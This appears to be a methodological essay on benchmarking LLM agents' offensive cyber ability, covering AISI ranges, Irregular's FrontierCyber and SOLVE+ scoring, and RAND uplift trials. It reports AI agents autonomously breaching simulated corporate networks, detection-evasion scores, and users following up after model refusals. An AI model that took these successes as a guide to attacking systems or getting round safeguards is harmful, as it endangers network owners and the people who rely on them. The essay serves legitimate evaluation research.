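Testing more models would help only partly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists five models that were tested on both a 71-task CTF suite and The Last Ones. With only five models, a rank correlation must be perfect to be significant at the usual 5% level, and any two skills that improved with each release would correlate perfectly. The two tests also shared most of their method. AISI ran both with large token budgets and told the agent whether it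 had succeeded, so some of the agreement could come from how well each model uses many tokens and repeated tries.

*AgentCyberRange* compares two stages of an attack. Six systems, each a model in a coding harness, attacked 15 real web applications and, in separate tests, tried to spread through eight simulated company networks. The rank correlation between the two stages is 0.99 when based on averages over three runs, but only 0.61 when based on single runs. The systems probably differ in something that helps at both stages, but a single run is too noisy to show it reliably.

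The systems ranked in the same order at both stages, but success rates on CTF tasks poorly predict success rates here. GPT-5.5 found and exploited only 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. Realism may not account for the whole drop, because GPT-5.5 also had a smaller budget than in AISI's tests. One cause was that agents often failed to find the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the front page and 11% of those six away. When the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable and to what, its success rate doubled to 33.0%. A typical CTF challenge has few pages, so this kind of failure is unlikely there.

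### A hardened network with no planted route

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the goal. The agent starts on a Kali machine with no login details and has to recover the password hash of the research domain's administrator.

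Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. From its 12 successes, we can say with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on the simulated network is above about 74%, but repeated runs on one network can't show how the rate would vary between networks.

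The network was less well defended than its description suggests. It had automated endpoint protection, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. AISI had switched off some of Windows's built-in password protection because it didn't work well on nested virtual machines. OpenAI's safeguards were also off.

A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines on its edge. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router, the mistake doesn't explain why only the newer models succeeded. AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the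 network separately.

AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is reasonable for this network, since a better harness or larger budget could only raise the models' best performance. The results may not be a floor for networks with a security team watching, where success could be much rarer.

A high score on an easier range can also reveal little about performance on a harder one, such as Zero Energy. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, but it never solved Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several other tests, from short tasks to attacks on real software.

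| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | None | 11 of 11 completed runs |

The longer and harder tests separated the two models much more clearly than the short tasks did. A possible reason, given in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, is that models that do well on single tasks often fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

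The scores for evading detection are the best discriminant evidence in the table, because they barely changed while nearly everything else improved. They suggest that avoiding detection is partly separate from breaking in, but they come from only a few of the 22 short tasks and need replication. AISI's ranges give an agent little reason to avoid detection, so a high score there isn't good evidence of whether an agent can do so. Some networks in AgentCyberRange contained decoys, and agents repeatedly triggered them.

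### Rating difficulty on real systems

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* replaces simulated targets with real phones, routers, databases and browsers that have no planted flaws. Irregular sets the agent's starting position, tools, budget and objective, such as reading the contacts on a phone, but lets the agent choose how to attack. It confirms success by checking whether the agent has obtained a hidden value that only a successful attack can reveal.

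The difficulty of a challenge with no known solution is hard to judge, so Irregular predicts it before any model runs. The prediction uses features such as the programming language, how much scrutiny the code has already had, the agent's starting privileges and the probable length of the attack. Irregular then checks its predictions against what the models achieved, including partial progress. To detect partial progress, it might, for example, install an app with an unusual name on a phone. If an agent with only browser access mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

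| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

The predictions worked poorly below the Elite level. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones, although chance could explain that nine-point difference. The gap between the two models was also much larger on Easy challenges, whereas the Rasch model predicts the same gap on every task. Averaging tasks of mixed difficulty can distort the gap, but the pattern is still a reason not to treat the labels as measured difficulties, since a "Hard" challenge may not be harder than a "Medium" one.

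FrontierCyber handles comparisons over time more carefully. A flaw that nobody knew about in June may be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier, so Irregular compares models only if they ran at the same time on the same version of the suite. Real systems can also be configured without important defences. GPT-6 Astra found a way to run its own code in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain the attack.

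For complete attacks, Irregular uses a scoring system that it describes in *Introducing SOLVE+*. The people who design a scenario divide it into steps and rate each step from 0 to 10 on five skills: finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits, gathering information, avoiding detection and deceiving people. The ratings refer to human difficulty, from newcomer to top expert. If *c*ᵢ is the rating for skill *i* and *n* is the number of skills, the difficulty of the step is

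$$s=\ln\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{c_i}-(n-1)\Big)$$

The hardest skill largely determines a step's score. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2, and a step rated 3.0 for both scores 3.7. The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score, and Irregular adds up to two points for planning, the sixth skill. Irregular applied the system to a ten-step attack based on the methods of APT29, a group widely linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4 and the whole scenario scored 5.4, including 0.8 for planning.

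These formulas are assumptions about how difficulty combines, and they may not hold for models. Ten steps rated 3.0 each give a scenario rating of 5.3 before planning is included. That rating is the same for every agent, but an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would finish the scenario 90% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish it 11% of the time. Irregular reports the individual step scores as well as the total, which helps evaluators locate the failures, but they would still have to estimate difficulty for AI from the agents' results.

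Irregular sells evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that older benchmarks no longer suffice, though the saturation of those benchmarks is well documented elsewhere. It tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI and says leading laboratories have used SOLVE, the predecessor of SOLVE+. Irregular also helped build AISI's advanced CTF tasks, so AISI's tests and Irregular's are not fully independent checks on each other.

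### A general factor and the link with coding

Agreement between hacking tests would be weak evidence that they measure hacking ability if scores from AI tests on unrelated subjects agreed just as closely. Desai and colleagues examined this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Models' rankings correlated about as strongly between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as among benchmarks of the same kind. For one reasoning benchmark and one knowledge benchmark, estimating two separate abilities per model predicted its answers hardly better than estimating one. These results suggest a general factor, a single underlying dimension that affects results on many different tests.

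Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Some benchmarks also seemed to measure the wrong thing. For example, rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives a reason to be cautious about general factors. Larger models usually do better on every test, so a statistical model that leaves out size will tend to find one dominant "ability" that is really a stand-in for size. The structured capabilities model that Kearns proposes puts size in as a cause of the abilities. In a simple linear form,

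$$\theta_{ik}=\alpha_k+\beta_k s_i+u_{ik},\qquad y_{ij}=\sum_k\lambda_{jk}\theta_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *s* is the size of AI model *i*, θ is its level of ability *k*, *u* is the part of that ability that size doesn't explain, and *y* is its score on test *j*. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unseen tests better than one based on scaling laws.

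Neither study shows how hacking ability relates to general capability. Desai and colleagues' capability tests cover reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. They excluded every task that takes more than one turn, which rules out agent benchmarks such as Cybench, and did not remove the general factor from their correlations. Kearns used text-based problems from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. For hacking benchmarks, the studies serve as a warning that two scores can agree because both rise with something more general.

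The same problem arises with coding. AISI regards growing cyber skill as a by-product of improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Its cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results. Suppose that scores on a hacking test and a coding test correlate at 0.90 across models, and that each also correlates at 0.90 with general progress. The correlation that remains after removing general progress is

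$$\frac{0.90-0.90\times0.90}{1-0.90^2}=0.47$$

If each test instead correlated at 0.95 with general progress, almost no correlation would remain. A raw correlation of 0.90 is therefore compatible with either a substantial specific link between hacking and coding or no such link.

A hacking test can be good even if its scores correlate highly with programming ability. Writing an exploit is programming, so a test on which strong programmers had no advantage would probably leave out much of the job. The test is weak if a good programmer with no knowledge of security can pass it, as with the InterCode-CTF tasks that only require an agent to run a provided script. SOLVE+ leaves out ordinary software engineering, including most malware writing, because other benchmarks cover it. This makes its score more specific to security, but the score then omits the ability to write reliable software, which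 an attacker also needs.

A more useful check is whether adding CTF scores to coding scores improves predictions of cyber range results. If it doesn't, evaluators could have used the coding benchmark alone. But when the two scores correlate at 0.90, estimating their separate effects requires about five times as many models as it would if they were unrelated, and the five models with results on both of AISI's tests are far too few. Experiments that help the agent with only one part of the work are more practical. When an agent fails, evaluators could tell it where the vulnerability is on one rerun and give it a working exploit on another, then see which kind of help lets it succeed.

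### What an agent adds to a person

Uplift is the difference between people's success at attacks with AI and without it. Even an excellent test of what an agent can do alone does not measure uplift directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks. Half of the participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

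Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the effects were not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out moderate effects. With 157 people in two equal groups and success rates near 50%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 8 points, and the error is larger for novices alone.

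The novices' biggest gains came on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help in getting started. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group had to follow up at least three times. An agent test with safeguards switched off would not measure the obstacle that refusals create.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with programs that had hung.

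The later study used newer models and ran them as agents instead of having them give advice in a chat window, so either or both changes could explain the sharp contrast with the trial. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code and giving new volunteers the 2026 models as chatbots would separate the two effects. One agent also built on progress that a different model had left on the target. RAND treats this as a realistic danger because attackers can exploit systems that others have already broken into, but a run that starts partway through an attack overstates what the agent can do from the beginning.

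Uplift is *t* − *h*, where *t* is the success rate of people with access to the agent and *h* is the success rate of people working alone. People who can install the agent and leave it to work should do at least as well as it does, so their uplift should be at least *a* − *h*, where *a* is the agent's own success rate. On RAND's harder challenges, *h* was close to 0 and *a* close to 1, so this minimum would be close to the largest uplift possible. Sperisen and colleagues therefore have good grounds for their conclusion about novices, but they inferred it without testing any novices with the agent. The trial showed that people don't always get as much help from a model as it can give. SOLVE+ does not account for this difference, because it treats a model that solves an expert-level step as giving any user expert-level ability.

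### Capability and risk

The RAND studies support a broader objection that capability scores leave out who would attack, whom they would attack and what damage would follow. A model that greatly improves what a novice can do may add little for a skilled group. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of offence alone omit what defenders gain from AI. Cost also matters, because someone attacking thousands of poorly protected targets may prefer a weaker model that is far cheaper to run, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, to a stronger one.

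A capability test doesn't have to measure risk. Knowing whether a model can exploit a certain class of flaw is useful in itself, and remains useful when attackers, defences and prices change. Some decisions also depend on capability by design. OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Showing that a model has reached that level doesn't require predicting how many people would misuse it.

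This reply holds only for claims about capability. OpenAI's definition refers to hardened real systems, so a perfect score on Cybench would not establish that a model meets it. A claim that releasing a model will cause more successful attacks also needs evidence about users, safeguards and defenders. The NCSC's Peter Haigh distinguished between the two kinds of claim when commenting on Zero Energy. He said the results neither proved that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor showed that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

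Evidence of harm would have to come from actual attacks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security analysts build a shared database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. Researchers could then check whether models with higher benchmark scores appear in successful attacks more often, after adjusting for how many people use each model and how strictly it refuses. The database would miss attackers who run open models on their own machines, and a heavily restricted model would appear harmless in it however capable it was.
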